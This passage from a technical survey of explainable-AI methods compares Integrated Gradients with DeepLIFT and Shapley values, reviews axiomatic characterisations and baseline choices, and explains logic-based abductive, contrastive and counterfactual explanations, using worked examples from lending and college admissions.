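| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
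|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, an average slope of 1/2. In g, both rise from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. Both networks handle x₂ identically up to that ReLU, but the DeepLIFT score of x₂ doubles from f to g. LRP also gives the two networks different scores.

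The example needs two features because the chain rule holds for a single chain of functions, where the intermediate differences cancel. The rule fails when several features share a component, because the component's average slope then depends on all of them together. Sundararajan and colleagues state the failure as an inequality for a single chain, but the two sides are equal in that case. Smaller steps reduce the error, and Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink.

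### The Integrated Gradients formula

Integrated Gradients averages the ordinary gradient over all the points on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the instance x, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the instance. In the network with one input, the slope is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, as sensitivity (a) and completeness require. The bank's linear model has constant slopes, so the formula reproduces Alice's scores of −40 and −5 against the average applicant.

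Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function. Sensitivity (b) holds because a feature that the function ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration both preserve weighted sums, so the scores for a × f₁ + b × f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times the scores for f₂. A feature with the same value in the instance and the baseline gets a score of zero because of the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′. If only one feature differs, its score must therefore equal the whole difference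 in the predictions, by completeness, so sensitivity (a) holds.

The derivation of completeness assumes that the function is smooth, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it was enough for the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under two stronger conditions: the function's steepness has an upper limit, which is true of common networks, and the function is differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂), which has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the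 Integrated Gradients scores do not exist there.

In practice, developers replace the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly the difference in the predictions, and if they don't, the sum needs more points.

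### The argument that no other method will do

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the instance. A path method uses some route γ, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( γ(α) ) × γᵢ′(α) dα,

which is the part of the change in output that comes from feature i's own movement. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an instance of (1, 1). On a graph of the path, the score of x₁ is the area under the curve and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ nothing and x₂ everything.

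Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path in two steps. They stated first that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and then that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the function's output. A method preserves symmetry if two such features get equal scores whenever they have equal values in the instance and equal values in the baseline. To prove the second step, they supposed that one feature's value is larger than the other's on some stretch of the path, and constructed a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch, which gives the two features different scores.

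The first step is wrong as worded because an average of several path methods satisfies the same four axioms but is not generally a path method. The 2017 paper acknowledges this in a remark. Changing the features one at a time also traces a path, so the single-baseline Shapley value, which the paper calls the Shapley-Shubik method, is an average over n! paths, one for each order of the features. It also preserves symmetry. The theorem the first step relies on already allowed for averages. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) represents methods as sums of path methods, and an earlier working paper by Friedman describes them as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many paths.

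### The gap between costs and networks

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first step is false for networks, even when corrected to include averages. Friedman's theorem concerns people who share a project's cost according to how much each demands. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, varies smoothly, and never falls when a demand rises, so no one's share may be negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's setting excluded.

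Their counterexample is x₁ × x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the instance (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg because x₁ is 0. On the second leg x₁ raises the output by 1, and on the third x₂ lowers it by 1. The scores are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, even though x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the instance. This method satisfies all four axioms but is not an average over monotone paths, on which each feature moves only towards its final value. Monotone paths could not produce a negative score here, because the product never falls when either feature rises.

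Without a further condition, the scores can be arbitrarily large. With the instance (1, 1), a path can circle the edge of the square n times before taking the diagonal, which gives scores of ½ + n and ½ − n that still add up to 1. Such detours can also break sensitivity (a), so completeness does not imply sensitivity (a) in general. On the three-leg path, the model x₁ × (1 − x₂) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, even though x₁ is the only feature that differs from the baseline.

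Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their instance values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. To prove this, they add a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never falls, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths mostly avoid the kinks. They leave open whether the original four axioms allow only averages of path methods when non-monotone paths are included.

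The additional axiom is easy to accept for input features. It also repairs Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem, which used a proportionality condition to single out Integrated Gradients, because the proof relied on the cost-sharing literature in the same way.

### Why symmetry does not force a straight line

Lerma and Lucas found that the second step also has a gap. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the instance and equal values in the baseline. Two such features must change together along the path, but otherwise the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path method that uses the straight line when such a pair exists and a curve when none does. They called the method artificial and saw no reason to use it.

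Serial cost sharing, one of the path methods that Friedman studied, is a less artificial case. All the features move at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its final value, so the scores depend on the choice of units. For x₁ × x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the instance (1, 3), the serial path follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and then raises x₂ alone. This gives scores of 0.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to each. Measuring x₂ in units three times as large, so that its value is 1, changes the serial scores to 1.5 each.

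That dependence suggests adding affine scale invariance, the requirement from the previous section that a temperature get the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add this condition and report that strengthening the symmetry axiom alone is not enough. With affine scale invariance, one can choose units in which every feature goes from 0 to 1. All the features then have equal values at the start and at the end, so symmetry preservation forces them to stay equal along the whole path, which makes the path a straight line. It remains straight when converted back to the original units.

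### Four sets of axioms for one method

This is the first of the four characterisations in their paper. The other three do not assume that the method uses a path.

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
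| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods, for very smooth functions | The rule for products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each score must then be proportional to the feature's value, just as investors in a common fund receive returns in proportion to what they put in. Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change. If the output never rises faster with feature i than with feature j anywhere between the baseline and the instance, then i's score per unit must not exceed j's. The comparison may also involve two different models. (For networks with ReLUs, the third characterisation needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not use derivatives.)

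Single-baseline Shapley values violate both conditions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and instance (1, 3), the prediction is 64. Integrated Gradients divides it into 16 and 48, a ratio of 1 to 3, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45.

The theorem in the last row starts from how a method scores products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂. With a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values split it equally, since the output is zero unless both features are present. Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, giving x₁ a share of 100/101, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider more equitable. If a method splits all such products in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for a smooth function are the limits of its scores for the function's polynomial approximations, it must be Integrated Gradients.

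These theorems are sound, but each relies on at least one condition that someone could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for investments than for machine learning. They treat the distinctive conditions as showing where Integrated Gradients is preferable, and think there is probably no single best attribution method.

### A case where the two main methods disagree

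Suppose a lender sets a customer's credit limit at the smaller of two amounts, x₁ based on income and x₂ based on collateral. The model is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the instance. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller amount, so only x₁ affects the output, and the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The Shapley-Shubik method raises one feature at a time and averages over both orders. The limit stays at 0 until the second feature is raised, when it increases to 1, so each feature scores 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the mathematical example, called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

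The two results are answers to different questions. If the customer wants to know what is keeping the limit from being higher, the answer is income. If they want to know what the limit required, the answer is both amounts, since the limit would have been zero with only one of them.

With the min function, Integrated Gradients can lower a feature's score when the feature's value rises. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the score of x₁ falls from 0.9 to 0, although a rise in x₁ never lowers the credit limit. Its Shapley score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that small changes in the instance have only a limited effect on Integrated Gradients scores when the gradient changes gradually, but that this guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions. The fall in the score of x₁ also violates the monotonicity condition that Sundararajan and Najmi used to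 single out single-baseline Shapley values. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, call the cost-sharing counterpart of this condition demand monotonicity, and show that together with scale invariance it characterises averages over orders, the family to which Shapley-Shubik belongs.

Sundararajan and colleagues had practical objections to the alternative. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and going through even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The intermediate images are also patchworks of the photograph and the baseline, unlike anything in the training data. (The intermediate images on the straight line from a black baseline are dimmed copies of the photograph, which may be unfamiliar to the network too, though less strange.)

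### Choosing the baseline for a gradient method

None of the characterisations specifies which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the prediction is close to zero, so that the scores effectively divide up the prediction. The baseline should also contain no signal, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of that picture would then appear in the explanation of an elephant photograph. A black image and random noise both meet these two conditions, though black tends to give cleaner visualisations. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. They justify this choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

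A drawback of a black baseline is that black pixels score zero because they do not differ from it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels score zero even if the network recognises the bird by its colour. Alice's income got zero for the same reason when the baseline was a debt-free applicant with the same income.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the baseline matters on 500 photographs, using a benchmark that combines the effects of inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels. Higher scores are better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 with the same baselines. Its advantage is large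 with the black baseline and almost disappears with the blurred one, so the result of a comparison using only one baseline would depend on which was chosen. One objection to the benchmark is that it alters the images, so the network may be reacting to unfamiliar pictures.

Many researchers respond by averaging the scores over multiple baselines. According to *FRInGe* (2026), Sturmfels and colleagues argued that each baseline encodes a different notion of what it means for a feature to be missing, and Expected Gradients averages over baselines drawn from the data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the axioms still hold in modified form. For example, completeness now means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. Positive and negative scores can still cancel, as they did for Shapley values.

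Other methods change the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a curve, relying on the fact that a path method still keeps the original axioms, except possibly symmetry preservation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses paths that follow a causal graph of the features. It proves that its method satisfies most of the 2017 axioms, some under extra conditions on the graph, and acknowledges that the method fails one. The axioms have thus become a checklist for new methods, but so many methods satisfy most of them that the checklist gives little help in choosing one.

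### Whether implementation should matter

The case for implementation invariance is strongest when the user cares about what the model does. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can end with different parameters and the same function. A refused applicant should not get a different explanation depending on which run the bank used. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes a similar argument about a method that looks for interactions between features in a network's first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method's results may reflect unimportant details of the structure.

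An engineer who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs to learn about its structure, but any score that satisfies the axiom is identical for two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Such scores may still provide a clue. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a chemistry network, atoms in the same molecule got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. The researchers had to examine the network itself to find the cause, which was a flaw in the architecture that kept information about neighbouring atoms from mixing properly.

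Gradient methods can also produce scores for a network's internal neurons. If Hⱼ is the value of neuron j in some layer and G is the rest of the network after that layer, the neuron's conductance is

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × dHⱼ/dα dα,

the part of the change in output that passes through that neuron as the input moves along the straight line. These scores depend on the implementation, since another network for the same function may have no corresponding neuron. A neuron's value can also rise and then fall along the way, so its path need not be monotone, and the argument for excluding such paths does not carry over from inputs to neurons.

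Lundstrom and colleagues tested a version of this on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons in one layer by their contribution to the scores of the pixels around the right-hand light, then switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the highlighted pixels moved to the left-hand light. When they instead switched off the 1% of neurons with the highest conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the highlighted pixels scattered. The intervention is better evidence about the mechanism than a heatmap alone, though the result comes from a single photograph.

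Dropping implementation invariance does not by itself produce an account of how a network works. DeepLIFT's scores for f and g differ, but one cannot tell from the scores that one network subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. Such an account also needs a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses a theorem that if any translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps is acceptable, then under mild conditions every network that gives the right outputs implements every algorithm for the task. An engineer who asks which algorithm a network uses must therefore restrict the translations, much as someone who asks for feature scores must choose a baseline.

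## Logical definitions: abductive and contrastive explanations

A feature score measures a contribution relative to a baseline. Abductive and contrastive explanations need no baseline, because their definitions compare the instance with every input in the feature space. They also satisfy implementation invariance, because their definitions refer only to κ.

### Prime implicants and diagnosis

Abductive explanations build on the idea of a prime implicant, which Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey used in the 1950s to simplify long logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that entails it, and a prime implicant is one with no unnecessary conditions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: they have a high grade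 average, have work experience or have applied before. "Passed the exam, applied before and has a high average" is an implicant of this rule, but not a prime one, because passing the exam and having applied before are enough.

A second source is Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. Suppose a circuit gives an output that it could not give if all its parts worked. A conflict is a minimal set of parts that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would account for the output. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one part from every conflict. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, applies this theory to explanations of a model's prediction. Each feature is treated as a part that "works" if it keeps its value in the instance, and the faulty output is any class other than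 the predicted one. The conflicts are then abductive explanations, and the diagnoses are contrastive explanations.

Two research groups brought these ideas to machine learning independently. In mid-2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed PI-explanations (PI for "prime implicant") for two-class classifiers, which they compiled into a standard logical form. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, started from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. They wrote the model as a set of constraints and used a solver, a program that determines whether constraints can all hold at once. This approach works for any model that can be written as constraints, including neural networks. The two definitions are equivalent, and Darwiche and Hirth later introduced a third name, "sufficient reasons". Ignatiev,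 Narodytska and colleagues (2020) gave the logical definition of contrastive explanations in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*.

### The formulas

Let F be the set of all features, v the instance and c = κ(v) its predicted class. A set of features S is a weak abductive explanation if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = c.

In words, every input that shares the instance's values for the features in S gets the class c, whatever its other values are. The full set F always qualifies, because only the instance itself shares all its values. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak one that is also minimal:

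S is a weak AXp, and no S′ ⊊ S is a weak AXp,

where S′ ⊊ S means that S′ leaves out at least one feature of S and adds none.

A set S is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in S) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

In words, changing only features in S can change the instance's predicted class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak CXp that is minimal in the same sense. F is again a weak CXp, unless the model gives every input the same class.

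Both weak properties are monotone, meaning that adding features to S preserves them. Fixing more features cannot break a guarantee, and letting more features change cannot remove a way of altering the class. A set that has one of these properties is therefore minimal if removing each feature on its own destroys the property, so there is no need to test every subset.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the classifier κ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃. It can represent a lender that approves applicants who either have both a permanent job (x₁) and a guarantor (x₂) or own a house (x₃).

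| Instance | Prediction | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 (approved) | {1, 2} and {3} | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 (refused) | {2, 3} | {2} and {3} |

The applicant in the first row has a house, a job and a guarantor. The house alone ensures approval, and so do the job and the guarantor together. This applicant would be refused only if they lost the house and either the job or the guarantor. The applicant in the second row has only a job. Having neither a house nor a guarantor ensures refusal, and gaining either would reverse it.

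An AXp can be much shorter than the path a model takes to a prediction. Marques-Silva's survey gives the example of a decision tree, trained on tic-tac-toe boards, that checks five squares to make one of its predictions. An x in both right-hand corners guarantees that prediction whatever the other three squares contain, so the only AXp has two features. Someone who took the tree's path as the explanation would wrongly conclude that all five squares were necessary.

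### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. For any instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) derived this duality from Reiter's theorem, but it also has a short direct proof.

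S fails to guarantee the prediction exactly when some input has the same values as the instance on S but is assigned a different class. Such an input differs from the instance only in features outside S, so if one exists, the complement F \ S is a weak CXp. Therefore, S is a weak AXp if and only if F \ S is not a weak CXp.

Suppose that S shares no feature with some CXp. Then F \ S contains that CXp and, by monotonicity, is a weak CXp, so S is not a weak AXp. Conversely, suppose that S is not a weak AXp. Then F \ S is a weak CXp, and removing its unnecessary features leaves a CXp that shares no feature with S. The weak AXps are thus exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the minimal ones are the AXps. Exchanging "AXp" and "CXp" throughout proves the other half. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves a version of the duality in a similar way.

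At (1, 1, 1), a set that hits both AXps, {1, 2} and {3}, must contain 3 and either 1 or 2, so the CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The minimal sets that hit both CXps are {3} and {1, 2}, which are the AXps. At (1, 0, 0), the only minimal set that hits both {2} and {3} is {2, 3}, and the minimal sets that hit {2, 3} are {2} and {3}.

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one AXp. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that relevance can equally be defined using CXps. If an AXp contains feature i, then removing i leaves a set that shares no feature with some CXp, and that CXp must contain i. All three features are relevant at (1, 1, 1). At (1, 0, 0) the job is irrelevant, although the lender considers it for other applicants. Irrelevance to one prediction is therefore weaker than the property in the dummy axiom, which concerns features that the model never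 uses.

By the same duality, a feature that occurs in every AXp is a CXp on its own, because it hits all of them. Some change to that feature alone would therefore alter the prediction. This is true of the guarantor and the house at (1, 0, 0), but of no feature at (1, 1, 1).

### Finding one explanation by deletion

The simplest algorithm for finding an AXp starts with all the features and tries to delete them one at a time. At each step, a solver searches for an input that matches the instance on the remaining features but gets a different class. If none exists, the feature is unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. At (1, 1, 1), the result depends on the order in which the features are tried.

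| Step | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | {2, 3} still guarantees approval: drop 1 | {1, 2} still guarantees approval: drop 3 |
| Second | {3} still guarantees approval: drop 2 | {2} does not: keep 1 |
| Third | The empty set does not: keep 3 | {1} does not: keep 2 |
| Result | {3} | {1, 2} |

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once because the guarantee is monotonic. If removing a feature breaks the guarantee, removing that feature after further deletions would also break it. A single test can still take very long for a complicated model. The same algorithm finds a CXp if it instead tests whether changing only the remaining features can still alter the class.

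Of the six possible orders, the four that do not begin with feature 3 return {3}, and the other two return {1, 2}. The applicant might learn that the house was enough for approval, or that the job and guarantor were, depending on a software setting unrelated to the application. Both explanations are correct, but they share no features. Someone who receives only one of them can conclude that the named features guarantee the decision and are relevant to it, but not that the other features are irrelevant.

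This matters most when someone is checking for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second college whose rule also counts a rich hometown in an applicant's favour. Susan passed the entrance exam, has a high grade average, comes from a rich hometown, and has neither work experience nor an earlier application. Her admission has two AXps. One consists of the exam and the grade average, and the other consists of the exam and the hometown. An auditor who saw only the first would not learn from it that the college uses hometowns.

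The college could even keep the hometown out of Susan's explanation deliberately by trying it first, because deletion drops the first feature it tries whenever at least one AXp does not contain it. This would not work if every AXp contained the feature. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives the example of Luna, an applicant whose four AXps for admission all include her rich hometown.

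One response is to report all the explanations. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". At the first college, an applicant called Greg passed the exam, had applied before and had work experience, but did not have a high average. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience. Darwiche and Ji point out that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, although the complete reason may still have a compact formula.

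One can also report the explanation with the fewest features, which at (1, 1, 1) is {3}. This is harder to compute and does not always remove the arbitrariness. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives the example of a model that takes two integers and returns 1 unless both are zero or less. For the instance (3, 2), either number alone guarantees the result, so there are two smallest explanations.

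### What an AXp guarantees

An AXp guarantees that every input in the feature space with the stated values gets the stated class from this model. The class may still be wrong, and the features may not have caused anything outside the model. If the bank retrains the model, κ may change and the guarantee may no longer hold.

The guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur, so an AXp may contain features that are needed only because of those inputs. A single altered input is enough to make a set of features a CXp, and that input may also be impossible.

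Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, therefore treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. If C is the set of possible inputs, the condition for a weak AXp becomes

∀x: (x ∈ C, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = c.

In one of their examples, a model returns 1 if its two yes-or-no features are equal, and a constraint says that the first can be 1 only if the second is too. Suppose the first feature means "took the advanced course" and the second means "took its prerequisite". For a student who took both, the ordinary AXp contains both features, but with the constraint the advanced course alone is enough. For a student who took neither, one ordinary CXp contains only the advanced course, but changing only that feature would mean the student took the advanced course without its prerequisite, which the constraint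 forbids.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under the constraints, so explanations never need to get longer and sometimes get shorter. Classifying impossible inputs as negative instead can make explanations of positive decisions longer, because a set then has to rule out the impossible inputs as well. The constraints also have to be true, because the guarantee may fail for any real applicants they wrongly exclude. This risk is greatest when software infers the constraints from data, because a rare combination of values can look impossible.

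### Probable, nearby and wider guarantees

Even with realistic constraints, an AXp may contain too many features for a person to take in. Probabilistic AXps are shorter because they replace certainty with a threshold δ. A set S qualifies if

P( κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S ) ≥ δ.

Setting δ to 1 requires certainty, as in an ordinary AXp. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) also studies the dual sets, which it describes as the probabilistic counterpart of CXps. Changing the features in such a set alters the class with a probability above a threshold.

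The weak version of this condition is not monotone, because adding a feature to a set that satisfies it can produce a set that does not. The lender's classifier gives an example at the instance (1, 0, 1), with all eight inputs equally likely and δ = 0.7. With no features fixed, the probability of approval is 5/8, which is below δ. Fixing the job raises it to 3/4, so {1} qualifies. Fixing the absence of a guarantor as well lowers it to 1/2, so {1, 2} does not qualify. The example also shows that a probabilistic AXp can consist entirely of an irrelevant feature, in this case the job, since the only ordinary AXp here is the house.

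Without monotonicity, deletion can stop too early. Suppose two features each have three equally likely values, a, b and c, and the model returns 1 if both or neither are a. At the instance (a, a), fixing both features guarantees an output of 1, fixing only one gives it a probability of 1/3, and fixing neither gives it a probability of 5/9. With δ = 0.5, deletion keeps both features because removing either one lowers the probability below the threshold, even though the empty set would meet it.

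Distance-restricted AXps keep the certainty, but only for inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) presents them as a response to the difficulty of finding ordinary AXps for complex neural networks. Suppose distance is the number of features that differ. With a limit of one, no single change to the applicant at (1, 1, 1) leads to a refusal, so no feature needs fixing and the explanation is empty. With a limit of two, the explanations are again {1, 2} and {3}. An empty explanation means that the instance has no adversarial example (a slightly altered input that gets a different class) within that distance. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away, and someone has to choose the distance, much as a user of feature scores has to choose a baseline.

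A different weakness is that an ordinary AXp fixes exact values. Alice's explanation says that an income of exactly 20 thousand guarantees refusal, which is of little use to someone earning 21. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each value vᵢ with a set of values Eᵢ that contains it:

∀x: (xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = c.

Each set must be as large as possible, given the others. Alice's explanation then becomes an income below 30 thousand, since nobody below that level can reach 60 points. In the paper's example, a course grade depends on whichever is larger, the mark for an optional project or a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All the marks are out of 10. One student has 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project, and gets a B, which requires at least 7 but less than 9. A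 quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8 guarantee the B. The inflated explanation allows any quiz mark up to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8.

To find these sets, the algorithm starts from an AXp and enlarges one feature's values at a time, keeping each extension that preserves the guarantee. The order can again affect the result. Suppose Alice's bank approves an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and a debt of 10 thousand. Enlarging the income first gives "income of at least 35 and debt of at most 10", while enlarging the debt first gives "income of at least 50 and debt of at most 40". The first explanation covers a loss of income and the second covers more borrowing, but neither covers both at once. Izza and colleagues show that contrastive explanations can be inflated too, and that forms of the hitting-set duality still hold.

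### From permitting a change to ensuring one

A CXp identifies features that could be changed to get a different prediction. It is easy to mistake for advice, but it does not specify which new values would work. Alice's CXp is {income}, so some other income would get her the loan. Raising her income to 35 thousand would be enough, but raising it to 25 thousand would not. The abstract of the 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues describes contrastive explanations as changes that guarantee a different prediction, but the formal definition requires only that at least one change to the features produce a different prediction.

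Yes-or-no features avoid this ambiguity because each value can change in only one way. Even then, the new prediction may depend on features that the CXp does not mention. At (1, 0, 0), gaining a guarantor leads to approval only if the applicant keeps the job. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have happened under other circumstances, should include that condition.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a precise philosophical account of counterfactuals, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this account to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds. If inputs are closer when fewer features differ, the closest approved inputs to (1, 0, 0) are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the counterfactual is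 "with a guarantor or a house, the applicant would get the loan". However, a full explanation must cover all the closest inputs with another class, and there may be thousands of them, or infinitely many if features can take any numerical value.

In 2026 Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva proposed conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which avoid this search. Each has three parts: a set S of features to change, an input y that differs from the instance only in S and supplies the new values, and a set T of other features that must stay as they are. Together they must satisfy

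∀x: (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in S, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in T) → κ(x) ≠ c.

For (1, 0, 0), one such explanation changes x₂ to 1 and keeps x₁ at 1, which ensures approval with or without a house. Another changes x₃ to 1 and keeps nothing fixed.

The paper proves that the minimal sets S are exactly the CXps, so the new information is in y and T. To find them, the algorithm first computes a CXp and an altered input y that the model assigns to another class. It then computes an AXp for y that contains all the changed features, and the remaining features of that AXp form T. Such an AXp always exists. If some of y's values guaranteed the new class without one of the changed features, making only the other changes to the original instance would also produce the new class, and the CXp would not be minimal.

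For Alice, the CXp is {income}, and an income of 35 thousand with her other values unchanged gives exactly 60 points. The AXp for that altered input contains income and debt, so T is {debt}. The explanation is that the bank would approve her if she earned 35 thousand and still owed 10 thousand, however long she had lived at her address. The debt condition matters because another thousand of debt would put her below 60 points again.

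None of these definitions requires that the person be able to make the change. Liu and Lorini's example is a lender that accepts employed applicants who are male or own property. An employed woman who rents is rejected, and one CXp for that decision is her sex. She cannot act on this explanation, though a regulator could use it as evidence of discrimination.

### Whether abductive explanations are abduction

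In 2025 Labbaf and co-authors questioned the connection between AXps and abduction. In everyday use, abduction means inferring a hypothesis from an observation, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. The hypothesis may be false. An AXp involves no such hypothesis, because the feature values are already known and the prediction follows from them by deduction.

Marques-Silva's 2026 paper calls the objection a "disconcerting qualm" and replies with the standard definition of logic-based abduction. An abduction problem consists of a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with the theory, entails the observation. Here the theory describes the model, each hypothesis is that a feature has the instance's value, and the observation is the predicted class. The solutions are exactly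 the weak AXps, and the minimal solutions are the AXps.

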